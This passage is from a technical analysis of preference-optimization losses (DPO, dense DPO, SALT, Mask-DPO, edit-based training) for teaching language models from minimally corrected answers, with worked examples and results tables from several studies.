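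If the model processes the suffix in nearly the same way after either word, the upward and downward pushes on its weights nearly cancel as well. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens.

If people's preference depends only on the edited word, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of every answer containing "Chemistry" by the same factor. The model's distribution over what follows "Chemistry" then stays the same, and only the probabilities at the edited span change. But a corrected pair shows only one suffix, so the DPO loss doesn't distinguish between lowering the probability of "Chemistry" and lowering the probability of the words after it.

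Experimental results are mixed. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the DPO loss token by token, so that each token's reward is $\beta$ times its own $\Delta$. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed a 38k offer to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. The rewards for the changed words stood out, while those for the other words, including the words between the two errors, stayed about the same. The researchers call this a qualitative observation that needs a larger study. They also trained on ordinary preference pairs, so the test doesn't show what a model learns from minimal edits.

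Fodeh and colleagues found more leakage in models that extract information from text and write it as JSON, a format of labelled fields and brackets. The chosen record is correct, and the rejected one contains a planted error, often of a kind the model had made on other data. Only 20% of the tokens in one dataset and 13% in the other carry content that the evaluation scores. They measured where the gradient went and found that much of it could go to the other tokens, which they call gradient dilution. The same bracket follows different text in each record when the label before it differs, so its two terms need not cancel. JSON has far more repeated text than prose, such as field names, so these measurements may overstate the problem for biographies.

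### Two errors in one answer

The corrected pair about Yo-Yo Ma has two edits. The rejected answer is "Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris, is a renowned flutist." The chosen one has 1955 and "cellist". With $m$ for the words between the edits ("in Paris, is a renowned") and the final full stop left out, the difference becomes

$$
\big[\Delta(c_1\mid a) - \Delta(f_1\mid a)\big] + \big[\Delta(m\mid a\,c_1) - \Delta(m\mid a\,f_1)\big] + \big[\Delta(c_2\mid a\,c_1 m) - \Delta(f_2\mid a\,f_1 m)\big]
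$$

The first bracket is a span contrast like the one for Curie. In the last bracket, "cellist" follows the right year and "flutist" the wrong one, so the two words are never compared in the same context. Suppose the model gives "cellist" a probability of 0.40 and "flutist" 0.50 after either year. DPO then pushes on the scores at that position as follows.

| Word | After "born in 1955 …" | After "born in 1951 …" | Sum |
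|---|---|---|---|
| cellist | +0.60 | +0.40 | +1 |
| flutist | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| all others | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |

The sums equal the pushes that a single edit would produce. A birth year doesn't help predict an instrument, so the model probably treats the two contexts much alike, and the second edit works almost as if it were in its own pair. This no longer holds when the first error changes the model's predictions for what follows. If "Chemistry" in the Curie sentence led the model to name the wrong co-winner, DPO would lower the probability of that name after "Chemistry", but the model might never have written it after "Physics".

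Both edits also share one loss. Suppose training makes 1955 a thousand times likelier relative to 1951 but leaves the odds for the instrument unchanged. The pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.33 at $\beta = 0.1$, and to 0.03 at $\beta = 0.5$. With a weight of 0.03, the model learns almost nothing more from this pair about Ma playing the cello, because it has already learned his birth year. Giving each edit its own loss avoids this. The image descriptions that Yu and colleagues collected had 2.65 corrected segments on average, so pairs with several edits are normal.

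### Does DPO penalize the words that did not change?

In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) write that DPO "penalizes the entire rejected summary", which they think is unsuitable when most of its words also appear in the chosen one. *GAW-PO* (2026) objects more generally that DPO counts every rejected token the same, whether or not that token is responsible for the rejection. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls this uniform aggregation.

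The two answers in a corrected pair are identical up to the first edit, so DPO's reward and penalty cancel exactly over that prefix. After the edit, they need not cancel, because any words the answers still share follow different text. DPO raises the probability of a shared word after the correct text and lowers it after the false text.

Sometimes DPO should change the probability of a word that the editor left unchanged. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a doctor asks whether a patient has had any more chest pain, and the patient says no. The model's note reads "chest pain" and the edited note reads "Denies chest pain." The edit only adds a word, but the model's mistake was to start the note with "chest", and DPO corrects it by lowering the probability of "chest" as the first word. Similarly, when an editor deletes a false claim, the next unchanged word competes with the first word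 of the claim. A loss that ignored unchanged words would lose part of the signal in both cases.

Yao and colleagues also tested DPO. Their data came from clinical notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations and that doctors and scribes had corrected in the course of their work. The editors changed only about 6% of the tokens. The researchers trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on 1,279 examples in three ways: imitating the edited notes, DPO, and SALT, their own loss, which treats changed and unchanged words separately.

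| Training | ROUGE-1 | Meteor | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the edited notes | 0.381 | 0.292 | 0.368 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.379 | 0.301 | 0.484 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.372 | 0.291 | 0.532 |
| SALT | 0.394 | 0.320 | 0.591 |

Meteor, like ROUGE-1, measures overlap with a reference note. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which training has favored the chosen note over the rejected one. SALT did best on all three. Yao and colleagues explain DPO's result by the words that the two notes share. But DPO's reward accuracy (last column) was about chance, even though DPO directly optimizes something close to it, so a tiny model with little data may not have learned the preference. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and it is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

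### What a correction leaves in the difference

Yu and colleagues argue the opposite, that correcting segments leaves only the wanted behavior $Y_p$, without the shallow bias $Y_s$ or the random variation in wording $Y_n$.

Corrections remove most of $Y_n$ because the rest of the answer isn't rephrased, but the text after the first correction adds a different kind of noise. If 2.65 corrections fall at random in a 64-word description, the first comes about a quarter of the way in, and about 47 words follow it. Most of these words are unchanged, but all of them enter the loss with different contexts in the two answers. Yu and colleagues note that DPO treats corrected and unchanged segments equally, and they give the corrected ones more weight.

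$Y_s$ is harder to get rid of because it shows up only as a pattern across many pairs. If editors usually remove an object that isn't in the picture, the chosen answers are consistently shorter, and DPO can teach the model to be brief. Objects were the largest group of hallucinations that Yu and colleagues' annotators corrected, at 41%. The small edits in DeFacto also shortened the summaries.

Models do pick up such patterns. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs whose chosen answer always came from Gemma-2-9B and whose rejected answer always came from Mistral-7B, a weaker model. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most after training, five were emoji tokens and most of the others were formatting marks. These tokens were also more common in the Gemma answers. In a second test, they trained the model to prefer human solutions to school mathematics problems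 over its own. Its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and it began to write repetitive, meaningless calculations. Corrected pairs should contain much weaker patterns than these, but a model would learn patterns in the editors' changes in the same way.

### Measuring the wanted difference

Huang and Goyal also turned the idea into a number, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), meant to measure how much of the difference between two answers is wanted difference:

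$$
\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}
$$

- $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, the chosen answer's score from a reward model minus the rejected answer's.
- $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other.
- $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers under the reference model.

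The numerator is zero when the reward model gives both answers the same score and negative when it scores the rejected answer higher. The denominator grows with every difference between the answers, including unwanted ones.

The researchers built several training sets from the same 60,000 prompts and used DPO to train three small chat models on them. They tested the models on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges whether their answers beat GPT-4's. The table gives length-corrected win rates for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which scored 12.6% before DPO training.

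| Training pairs | $e_\Delta$ | $p_\Delta$ | DCRM (× 10⁻⁵) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 427 | 32 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Answers from Mistral | 526 | 159 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| One Gemma and one Mistral answer, ranked by the reward model | 542 | 226 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| The same answers, Gemma's always chosen | 542 | 226 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

Across all the training sets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval. This was a little stronger than the best correlation for any of its three components alone, −0.55. On two other chat tests, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.20. The gain levelled off once DCRM passed about 7.5 in the units of the table.

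Huang and Goyal then chose the pair of sampled answers with the highest DCRM, instead of pairing the best-scoring answer with the worst. For LLaMA-2 trained on its own answers, the win rate was 22.4% either way, but with answers from Gemma and Mistral it rose from 14.1% to 16.8%. The win rate of a smaller model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, rose from 20.0% to 24.5% on such answers.

The most instructive result for corrected pairs came when Huang and Goyal left out parts of the formula. Pairing the two most similar answers, regardless of reward margin, gave LLaMA-2 a win rate of only 14.8%, barely above its starting point. Similar answers are useful only if the remaining difference is one the model should learn. Leaving out the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0%, though the model did worse on the other two tests. So it isn't clear that a small edit distance is an advantage in itself, at least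 among answers from the same model.

A corrected pair gets an extreme score on this measure. The Curie pair has an edit distance of 1 and a log-probability difference of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so the denominator is 2.7, compared with about 460 for the average pair of LLaMA-2's own answers. If its reward margin equaled the average for those pairs, its DCRM would be about 260 in the table's units, 35 times the level at which the gain stopped growing. The experiments included no pairs like this, so their correlation can't be extended that far.

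The reward margin in the numerator is also a problem. Huang and Goyal used a reward model that scores the general quality of an answer. Such a model may score a biography the same whether it says 1951 or 1955, and a good correction would then have a DCRM of zero. For factual training, a fact-checker would have to supply the margin.

DCRM also depends very little on how likely the model was to write the correction itself. If the model had given "Physics" a probability of one in ten thousand instead of 0.30, the DCRM of the Curie pair would be only about three and a half times lower, still far above that of any sampled pair.

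## Losses that give the changed words more weight

Plain DPO weights every token of an answer equally, so in the Curie pair it rewards halving the probability of 1903 after "Chemistry" as much as doubling the odds of "Physics".

Several groups have designed losses that use the record of which words the editor changed. To compare them, let $\delta_i$ be the change in the log-probability of token $i$ relative to the reference model. Plain DPO scores an answer by $\Delta(y) = \sum_i \delta_i$, so every token has equal weight.

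### Dense DPO: a weight of 5 on corrected segments

Yu and colleagues keep the DPO loss and change only the score. Their dense DPO replaces the sum with a weighted average:

$$
\Delta_{\text{dense}}(y) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in u}\delta_i + \gamma\sum_{i\in c}\delta_i\Big], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma\,|c|
$$

- $u$ is the set of unchanged tokens in the answer and $c$ the set of changed ones. In the chosen answer these are the corrections, in the rejected answer the false words they replaced.
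- $\gamma$ is the extra weight on changed tokens. Yu and colleagues set it to 5.
- $N$ is the total weight, and dividing by it is meant to keep longer answers from scoring higher.

If each word of the Curie sentence counts as one token, both answers have 16 unchanged tokens and one changed token, so $N = 21$. Doubling the odds of "Physics" against "Chemistry" widens the gap between the two scores by $5 \times 0.69/21 \approx 0.165$. Halving the probability of 1903 after "Chemistry" widens it by 0.033. So the useful change now widens the gap five times as much as the shortcut does.

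The shortcut is still there, though, because the nine suffix tokens have a combined weight of 9, against 5 for the changed word. The balance is similar in a typical answer from the dataset. If its 2.65 corrected segments come to five tokens out of 64, they make up 8% of the tokens and, at $\gamma = 5$, about 30% of the weight.

Dividing by $N$ has a side effect on the shared prefix $a$. In plain DPO the prefix cancels because both answers contain the same $\Delta(a)$. In dense DPO, $\Delta(a)$ is divided by $N_w$ in the chosen answer and by $N_l$ in the rejected one, which leaves

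$$
\frac{\Delta(a)}{N_w} - \frac{\Delta(a)}{N_l} = \Delta(a)\,\frac{\gamma\,(|f| - |c|)}{N_w N_l}
$$

where $|c|$ and $|f|$ are now the lengths of the correct and the false span. The difference is zero only if the two have the same number of tokens. Suppose an answer has 60 unchanged tokens, 40 of them before the edit, and the editor replaces three false tokens with one correct token. Then $N_w = 65$ and $N_l = 75$, and each prefix token keeps a weight of about 0.002. The correct token has a weight of $5/65 \approx 0.077$, so the 40 prefix tokens together weigh about as much as the correction.

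If the correction is shorter than the error, training raises the probability of the prefix, which is harmless if the prefix is true. If the correction is longer, training lowers that probability, even though the editor approved every word of the prefix. The effect is probably mild, because the model wrote the prefix and usually gives its tokens high probabilities already. But it grows with the difference in length, which is large when an editor deletes a whole sentence.

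Dividing by the total weight also loosens the tie to the reference model. Yu and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5$, but in an answer with five changed tokens out of 64 the total weight is 84, so the effective $\beta$ is $0.5 \times 5/84 \approx 0.03$ for changed tokens and 0.006 for the others. This helps when an answer contains several errors. In plain DPO, making one correction a thousand times more likely can leave almost no gradient for the others. In dense DPO, the same change lowers the pair's weight in the gradient only from 0.50 to 0.45. But the loss then rarely brings training to a halt by itself, so the length of training matters more. Yu and colleagues made seven passes over 1,400 pairs in batches of 32, or about 300 updates.

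### What the weight added to RLHF-V

Yu and colleagues took their 1,400 prompts from an existing instruction dataset and from GPT-4-written requests for image descriptions. The answers came from Muffin, a model that combines an image encoder with the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna. Besides objects, the annotators corrected positions (20% of corrections), numbers (17%), attributes such as color (10%) and actions (5%). Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

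The trained model hallucinated much less. The Object HalBench test compares the objects named in a description with a list of those in the picture. The share of descriptions that named an absent object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, compared with 13.6% for GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. The share of named objects that were absent fell from 24.5% to 7.5%.

The model may also have become a little less thorough. Its scores from GPT-4 as judge fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed descriptions and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning, while its scores for conversation and for informativeness on another test rose.

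Dense DPO was only one of three changes. Before the preference training, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions about images with answers written by people. They also stopped cropping the training images, because a crop can cut out an object that the text mentions. To see what each change contributed, they had people mark the hallucinations in answers to 146 test prompts. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of answers:

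| Training | Any hallucination | Object | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 109 (74.7%) | 49 | 24 | 38 |
| VQAv2 only | 95 (65.1%) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Full method with plain DPO | 84 (57.5%) | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| Full method with dense DPO | 81 (55.5%) | 32 | 11 | 21 |
| Dense DPO, images still cropped | 87 (59.6%) | 27 | 20 | 21 |

The full method cleared 28 answers of hallucinations, with VQAv2 accounting for 14 and the corrected pairs for the other 14. Plain DPO on the same pairs achieves 11 of the 14 from the corrected pairs. The extra weight adds the remaining three, half as many as are lost when the cropping is left out.

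Yu and colleagues take this as evidence for dense DPO, but a gap of three answers in 146 is well within chance, as each rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. Dense DPO also made fewer errors about positions and more about numbers. A second test shows a similar gap, 52.1% against 54.2%, but its 96 prompts are all among the 146. Assuming that they ran plain DPO in its standard form, the comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weight, because plain DPO lacks the division by $N$ too.

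Training on VQAv2 reduced errors about numbers from 38 answers to 25, but it did not reduce errors about objects or positions. Those errors fell only after the model trained on corrected pairs, whichever loss it used.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the model still inferred objects from the type of scene, for example by mentioning a person because the picture shows a street. They compared how often models hallucinated a scene's ten most common objects in pictures of that scene and in all pictures. The rate was higher in pictures of the scene by 9.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, another open model, 5.0 points for GPT-4V and only 1.7 points for their own model. They give no figure for Muffin, so it isn't clear how much of their model's small gap comes from the training.

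### SALT: separate terms for kept, added and removed words

Yao and colleagues drop DPO's comparison of whole answers. Their loss, SALT (sequence alignment (un)likelihood training), starts by lining up the model's text with the edited one, using an algorithm that biologists developed for comparing proteins. In their example the model writes "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the editor changes this to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The alignment keeps "patient" and "aspirin", marks "takes", "one" and "daily" as removed, and marks "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take" as added. Each group gets its own term:

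$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -\,w_k\sum_{\text{kept}}\log p_i \;-\; w_a\sum_{\text{added}}\log p_i \;-\; w_r\sum_{\text{removed}}\log(1-p_i)
$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to token $i$ given the text before it, and $w_k$, $w_a$ and $w_r$ are weights. Kept words appear in both texts, and the loss counts each appearance with its own context. Minimizing $-\log p_i$ makes a word more likely, as in ordinary supervised training. Minimizing $-\log(1-p_i)$, known as unlikelihood training, makes it less likely.

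The formula above follows the stated aims of Yao and colleagues. Their printed formula instead penalizes the added words, and an appendix gives removed words a weight of −1, which would turn the penalty on those words into a reward.

SALT and DPO do nearly the same thing at the edited word. With the probabilities assumed earlier for the Curie sentence (0.30 for "Physics", 0.60 for "Chemistry") and all weights equal to 1, SALT pushes the score of "Physics" up by 1.15 and that of "Chemistry" down by 1.20. DPO pushes them up and down by 1, before the pair's common factor is applied.

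The two losses differ on the words that did not change. DPO leaves the shared prefix alone, whereas SALT makes it more likely. This helps if the model gives a true word in the prefix a low probability, a case that Fodeh and colleagues say DPO ignores. But it also reinforces any error in the prefix that the editor missed, which DPO would leave untouched. This is a serious drawback for factual answers because automatic checkers accept many false claims.

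SALT and DPO can have opposite effects on the words that follow an edit. SALT makes the kept word "1903" more likely after both "Physics" and "Chemistry", while DPO makes it less likely after "Chemistry". SALT thus trains the model to write the wrong year for the Chemistry prize. This does little harm if the model stops writing "Chemistry" in that sentence, but a user who asks about the Chemistry prize may well get 1903 as the answer.

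The main experiment used the same corrected clinical notes as the comparison with DPO. T5-small, a small language model, wrote the original notes, and Yao and colleagues then trained it further with different parts of the loss. The table gives ROUGE-1 on a 0–100 scale, with 95% intervals over five random samples of training data. The older notes come from the data the model first learned the task on, and it scored 36.07 on them before this further training.

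| Loss | Edited notes | Older notes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the edited note | 57.77 ± 0.28 | 34.27 ± 0.21 |
| The same, with less weight on added words | 57.70 ± 0.25 | 34.46 ± 0.31 |
| The same, with more weight on added words | 57.84 ± 0.36 | 34.68 ± 0.25 |
| Model's own note only (kept and removed words) | 57.57 ± 0.66 | 34.47 ± 0.44 |
| Full SALT | 58.39 ± 0.57 | 34.79 ± 0.30 |

Changing the weight on the added words made no measurable difference, but the weights apparently ranged only from 0.5 to 1.2, far below the 5 that Yu and colleagues used. The full loss did best, beating plain imitation by 0.6 points, though their intervals overlap slightly.

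Yao and colleagues also counted how often the new notes contained words that the editors had removed. Compared with plain imitation, full SALT reduced those words by 5%, but it also reduced the words that editors had added by 7%. Training only on the model's own notes reduced both by about 17%, so penalizing removed words doesn't by itself teach the model what to write instead.

Unlike DPO, which uses a reference model, SALT does nothing to keep the model close to its starting point, and the scores of every version in the table fell on the older notes. When older examples were mixed in and SALT was applied to those too, the score on older notes recovered to 36.26 and the score on edited notes rose to 60.43. For the older examples, Yao and colleagues treated the original human-written note as if it were an edit of the model's note. Because the two texts were written independently, about 46%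 of the words differed, compared with 6% for real edits. They reduced this share to 19% by not penalizing isolated mismatches and by dropping the pairs that differed most.

In the GPT-2 comparison described earlier, SALT beat DPO. Imitation alone scored about the same as DPO on ROUGE-1, so the imitation in SALT can't explain its lead. However, Yao and colleagues tried only two values of $\beta$, and a better-tuned DPO might have come closer to SALT.

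### DPO against SALT on synthetic edits

*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two losses on larger models, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replacing the doctors as editors. The models were trained on 5,000 hospital notes to write discharge instructions for patients. The editors either improved summaries that a small model had written, which is close to making corrected pairs, or added errors to good reference summaries, which makes injected-error pairs.

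Mishra and colleagues measured factual accuracy with G-Eval, a score from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 gives after reading the note. Two medical students also compared 50 summaries from each trained model with those of the baseline, a model trained only to imitate reference summaries. "Wins" is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Pairs | Model | Editor | Baseline | DPO | SALT | DPO wins | SALT wins |
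|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | GPT-2 (1.5B) | GPT-3.5 | 3.96 | 4.44 | 4.12 | 66% | 53% |
| Corrected | GPT-2 (1.5B) | GPT-4 | 3.96 | 4.34 | 4.48 | 72% | 74% |
| Injected-error | GPT-2 (1.5B) | GPT-3.5 | 3.96 | 4.24 | 4.04 | 62% | 44% |
| Injected-error | GPT-2 (1.5B) | GPT-4 | 3.96 | 4.42 | 4.60 | 78% | 72% |
| Injected-error | Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-3.5 | 6.48 | 6.61 | 6.54 | 60% | 56% |
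| Injected-error | Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-4 | 6.48 | 6.71 | 6.82 | 60% | 74% |

SALT scored higher than DPO on G-Eval in all three settings with GPT-4 as editor and lower in all three with GPT-3.5. The likely reason, which Mishra and colleagues also give, is that GPT-3.5 made larger edits. The two summaries in a GPT-4 pair had a ROUGE-1 overlap of 0.73 in the correcting direction and 0.86 in the other, compared with 0.55 in both directions for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 often rewrote whole sentences, and aligning two differently worded sentences marks many correct words as removed. SALT then penalizes each of these words, while DPO is unaffected because it doesn't use an alignment.

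The differences are small, however. In the pairs corrected by GPT-4, the students preferred SALT to the baseline 74% of the time and DPO to the baseline 72% of the time. The test set had only 128 notes, and GPT-4 was both the editor and the G-Eval judge in half of the rows.

The chosen summaries may also have been no better than the originals. A doctor and two medical students compared ten examples and preferred the edited summary only 27% of the time when GPT-4 had edited it, and 33% when GPT-3.5 had. Both editing models were told to add medically essential details and leave out inessential ones, using at most five extra words, so correcting false statements was only implicit. The annotators found about half of GPT-4's additions helpful for factual accuracy, but only 12% of its omissions. The models trained on these pairs still improved by most measures, perhaps because this scale of factual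 accuracy also penalizes missing facts, so adding them improves the score.

Llama 2 is missing from the corrected rows because it did clearly worse than its baseline there. The flawed summaries came from the smaller model, so the pairs corrected errors that Llama 2 had not made. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the corrections were too simple for it. Yao and colleagues saw a weaker form of this effect when they trained T5-large on edits of T5-small's notes. Full SALT scored 63.47 on the edited notes, below the 64.28 of plain imitation, but it scored higher than imitation once they mixed in the older examples. Both results fit the idea that penalizing another model's errors helps less than penalizing one's own.

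Like Yao and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues print a formula that doesn't match its description. The sign on the term for the removed words would make the model more likely to produce those words.

### Mask-DPO: whole sentences in or out

*Mask-DPO* changes the weights in DPO for sampled pairs, without anyone correcting the text. Let $m_i$ be 1 if token $i$ belongs to a sentence labelled true and 0 otherwise. The difference inside the DPO loss becomes

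$$
\sum_{i\in y_w} m_i\,\delta_i \;-\; \sum_{i\in y_l}(1-m_i)\,\delta_i
$$

Only the true sentences of the chosen answer and the false sentences of the rejected one remain. Suppose the model has written these two biographies:

- Chosen: Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist. He was born in 1951.
- Rejected: Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist. He was born in 1951.

In plain DPO, the gradients from the two answers' second sentences nearly cancel, so the model keeps the wrong year. With the masks, the loss uses only the first sentence of the chosen answer but both sentences of the rejected answer, so it trains the model against "He was born in 1951".

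However, the pair doesn't contain the year 1955, so when 1951 becomes less likely, other wrong years become more likely along with 1955. The penalty also covers the whole sentence, including "He was born in", which is not false. The chosen answer has no matching sentence to make those words more likely again, so the model can lower the loss by no longer mentioning the birth date. This is the same outcome as deleting a claim, and may be acceptable depending on the purpose.

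A developer could apply the same masks to a corrected pair. The chosen answer, being entirely true, would keep all its sentences, while the rejected one would keep only the sentences with errors. Within an edited sentence, the words before the edit would cancel, as in plain DPO. The correct sentences elsewhere would get an upward push with nothing to offset it, so the model would imitate them, much as in SALT. This requires accurate labels, since a false sentence that the checker accepts in the chosen answer would get the same upward push.

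### Training on the replaced words alone

If the weight $\gamma$ in dense DPO grows without limit, the unchanged words drop out and only the changed ones remain. Edit-based training, the method of *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, goes that far, and it also deals with the suffix. It works on the long reasoning text that a model writes before its answer:

1. The model writes a text.
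2. An editor (a script, or GPT-5) finds the first place where the text breaks an instruction and replaces as little as possible. The replaced span is less than two tokens long on average.
3. The model discards the rest of its text and continues from the corrected word.
4. The editor looks for the next violation, and the cycle repeats for up to ten edits. If the text still breaks the instruction after that, the researchers drop it.

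The loss is $-\log \pi(y^\star \mid s)$ averaged over the replaced tokens, where $s$ is everything up to the violation and $y^\star$ is the replacement. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original version on the text it generated after each edit.

In the Curie sentence, this procedure would stop the model at "Chemistry", replace that word with "Physics" and let the model write the rest again. The suffix would then be the model's own continuation after "Physics", whereas in a corrected pair it is left over from the false sentence. The table shows which way each loss pushes the model's probabilities on a corrected pair like the Curie one.

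| Loss | Text before the edit | Correct word | False word | Text after the correct word | Text after the false word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | no push | up | down | up | down |
| Dense DPO | small push if the spans differ in length | up, weight 5 | down, weight 5 | up | down |
| SALT | up | up | down | up | up |
| Mask-DPO | up in earlier true sentences | up | down | up | down in the false sentence |
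| Edit-based | no push | up | down indirectly | held near the original | discarded |

The loss in edit-based training has no term for the false word. But probabilities sum to one, so raising "Physics" lowers the other words in proportion to their probability. With the earlier numbers, "Physics" gets a push of +0.70, "Chemistry" −0.60 and all other words together −0.10. The untested DPO version of the loss would give +1, −1 and 0. When the model strongly favors the false word, as it usually does in an error it actually made, the two versions differ little at the first step. They would differ more once the false word becomes less likely, because DPO keeps pushing against it directly.

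### Results of edit-based training

The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, with six kinds of instruction about how to reason: in capitals only, in JSON, in another language, within a word limit, without commas, or with a disclaimer. The offline version of the method trains on a fixed set of edits of the original model's texts, while the online version keeps generating new texts from the current model and editing those. The researchers compared the method with supervised training on the same edited texts that the offline version used, supervised training on complete texts by GPT-5, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards or penalizes a whole text, here for following the instruction.

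The table gives the percentage of texts that follow the instruction, for the six kinds of instruction used in training and for three new kinds. The last column gives accuracy on 400 olympiad mathematics problems without any such instruction.

| Training | Trained instructions | New instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Supervised, same edited texts | 40 | 5 | 61 |
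| Supervised, GPT-5's texts | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edit-based, offline | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edit-based, online | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The contrast between 40% and 87% is the best evidence in this group of studies that where the loss falls matters, since both models learned from the same texts. Supervised training on the whole text spreads the loss over everything the model had written anyway, so ten edited tokens in a 2,000-token text would make up only 0.5% of the loss. For the word limit, where an edit only has to end the reasoning at the right moment, the supervised model followed the instruction 7% of the time and the offline model 99.9% of the time. The ranking was the same for a second model, Nemotron, with 50% for supervised training, 79% offline and 96% online.

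The KL penalty doesn't explain the result, because the offline model still followed 85% of the trained instructions without it. But the share of new instructions the model followed fell from 68% to 30%, so the penalty seems to let the training carry over to unfamiliar instructions.

Online training does better than training on a fixed dataset on the instructions used in training, but much worse on new ones. The researchers suggest that once the model has corrected its most common violations, the new edits concentrate on the remaining violations within the six categories, while the fixed dataset keeps the full range of the model's original mistakes. For corrected pairs too, then, keeping the data on-policy throughout training is not an advantage in every respect.

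None of this concerns facts. Every edit that trains a model to reason in capital letters teaches the same rule, whereas an edit that replaces "Chemistry" with "Physics" teaches one fact about one person, and the next biography needs a different correction. The model could also already write in capitals before training, but it may not know the date or name that a factual edit supplies.

The procedure would also need changes. When the model returns to its original wording after an edit, the method treats the edit as failed and lengthens the replaced span until the model takes a different path. After a factual correction, though, the model should usually return to its original wording. Each time the model continues from a corrected word, it also writes new claims that someone has to check before the next edit, whereas most of the text in an ordinary corrected pair has already passed the check.

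One experiment comes closer to correcting content. The researchers used the online method to teach Qwen3-32B to draft an answer, review it against a constraint in the prompt, such as a forbidden word, and revise it if the review showed a violation. The editor corrected wrong reviews as well as missing steps. Accuracy rose from 85% to 96% on prompts with one constraint of a kind seen in training, but did not improve on other kinds. Of 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, the model flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded.

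## Is a corrected answer still on-policy?

A single corrected date can turn an answer into one the model would almost never write. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can't learn from such answers. They classify the corrected answers in RLHF-V and HA-DPO as off-policy and propose on-policy alignment (OPA), which fine-tunes the model on the corrected answers before DPO.

### The KL-divergence argument

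Their argument has four steps:

1. The model that minimizes the DPO loss also maximizes the RLHF objective, which is the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.
2. That divergence is a sum over every possible answer, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$.
3. Take an answer to which the trained model gives some positive probability, and let its probability under the reference model shrink toward zero. Its term in the sum then grows without limit.
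4. No finite reward makes up for an infinite penalty, so the trained model can't give that answer any probability.

They conclude that DPO can never teach a model an answer that its reference model would never write. They think an editor's version often has this problem because it comes from outside the model.

The third step describes a limit that a language model never reaches, because the model computes its probabilities with exponentials, which are never zero, and so gives every text some probability. Even when that probability is small, the penalty is modest. Suppose the reference model gives 1955 a probability of one in ten thousand and training raises it to 0.9. The KL divergence for that one word is then about 8, which at $\beta = 0.1$ takes 0.8 off the reward. A starting probability of one in a hundred million would only double the divergence, to about 16.

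The first step is also weaker than it looks for corrected pairs. The DPO loss contains no KL term. Training settles at the optimum of the RLHF objective when preferences in the data conflict, because a stronger preference would then fit some pairs worse. In corrected pairs the true version always wins, so raising its probability relative to the false version's always lowers the loss. In practice, the learning rate and number of training steps limit how far the model moves.

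Yang and colleagues also argue that when the chosen answer is improbable, the first updates raise its probability by a large factor, and the pair's weight in the gradient drops toward zero. By then the answer is still too improbable for the model to write.

The weight starts at 0.50, and how far it falls depends on $\beta$ and on how much less likely the correct word was than the false one before training. The table shows the weight once training has made the two words equally likely, if the rest of the text doesn't change.

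| Correct word at start | False word at start | Growth in odds needed | Weight left, $\beta = 0.1$ | Weight left, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 2-fold | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 90-fold | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 9,000-fold | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The argument holds up well at $\beta = 0.5$, because the gradient has almost vanished by the time an improbable correction becomes as likely as the error it replaces. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Yang and colleagues use, more than half of the initial weight remains even in the last row. But all the corrections in an answer share a single weight, so with three corrections like the one in the last row, the weight at $\beta = 0.1$ would fall to 0.06 by the time all three were as likely as the errors they replace.

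DPO pushes equally hard on the score of an edited word whether the word is likely or not, but an unlikely word starts further behind the false word it replaces. The false word's score starts 0.7 above the correct word's in the first row and 9.1 above it in the last. A short training run at a low learning rate can therefore teach the likely corrections and leave the unlikely ones unlearned, even without the kind of barrier the KL argument describes.

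### Measuring the edited words instead of the whole answer

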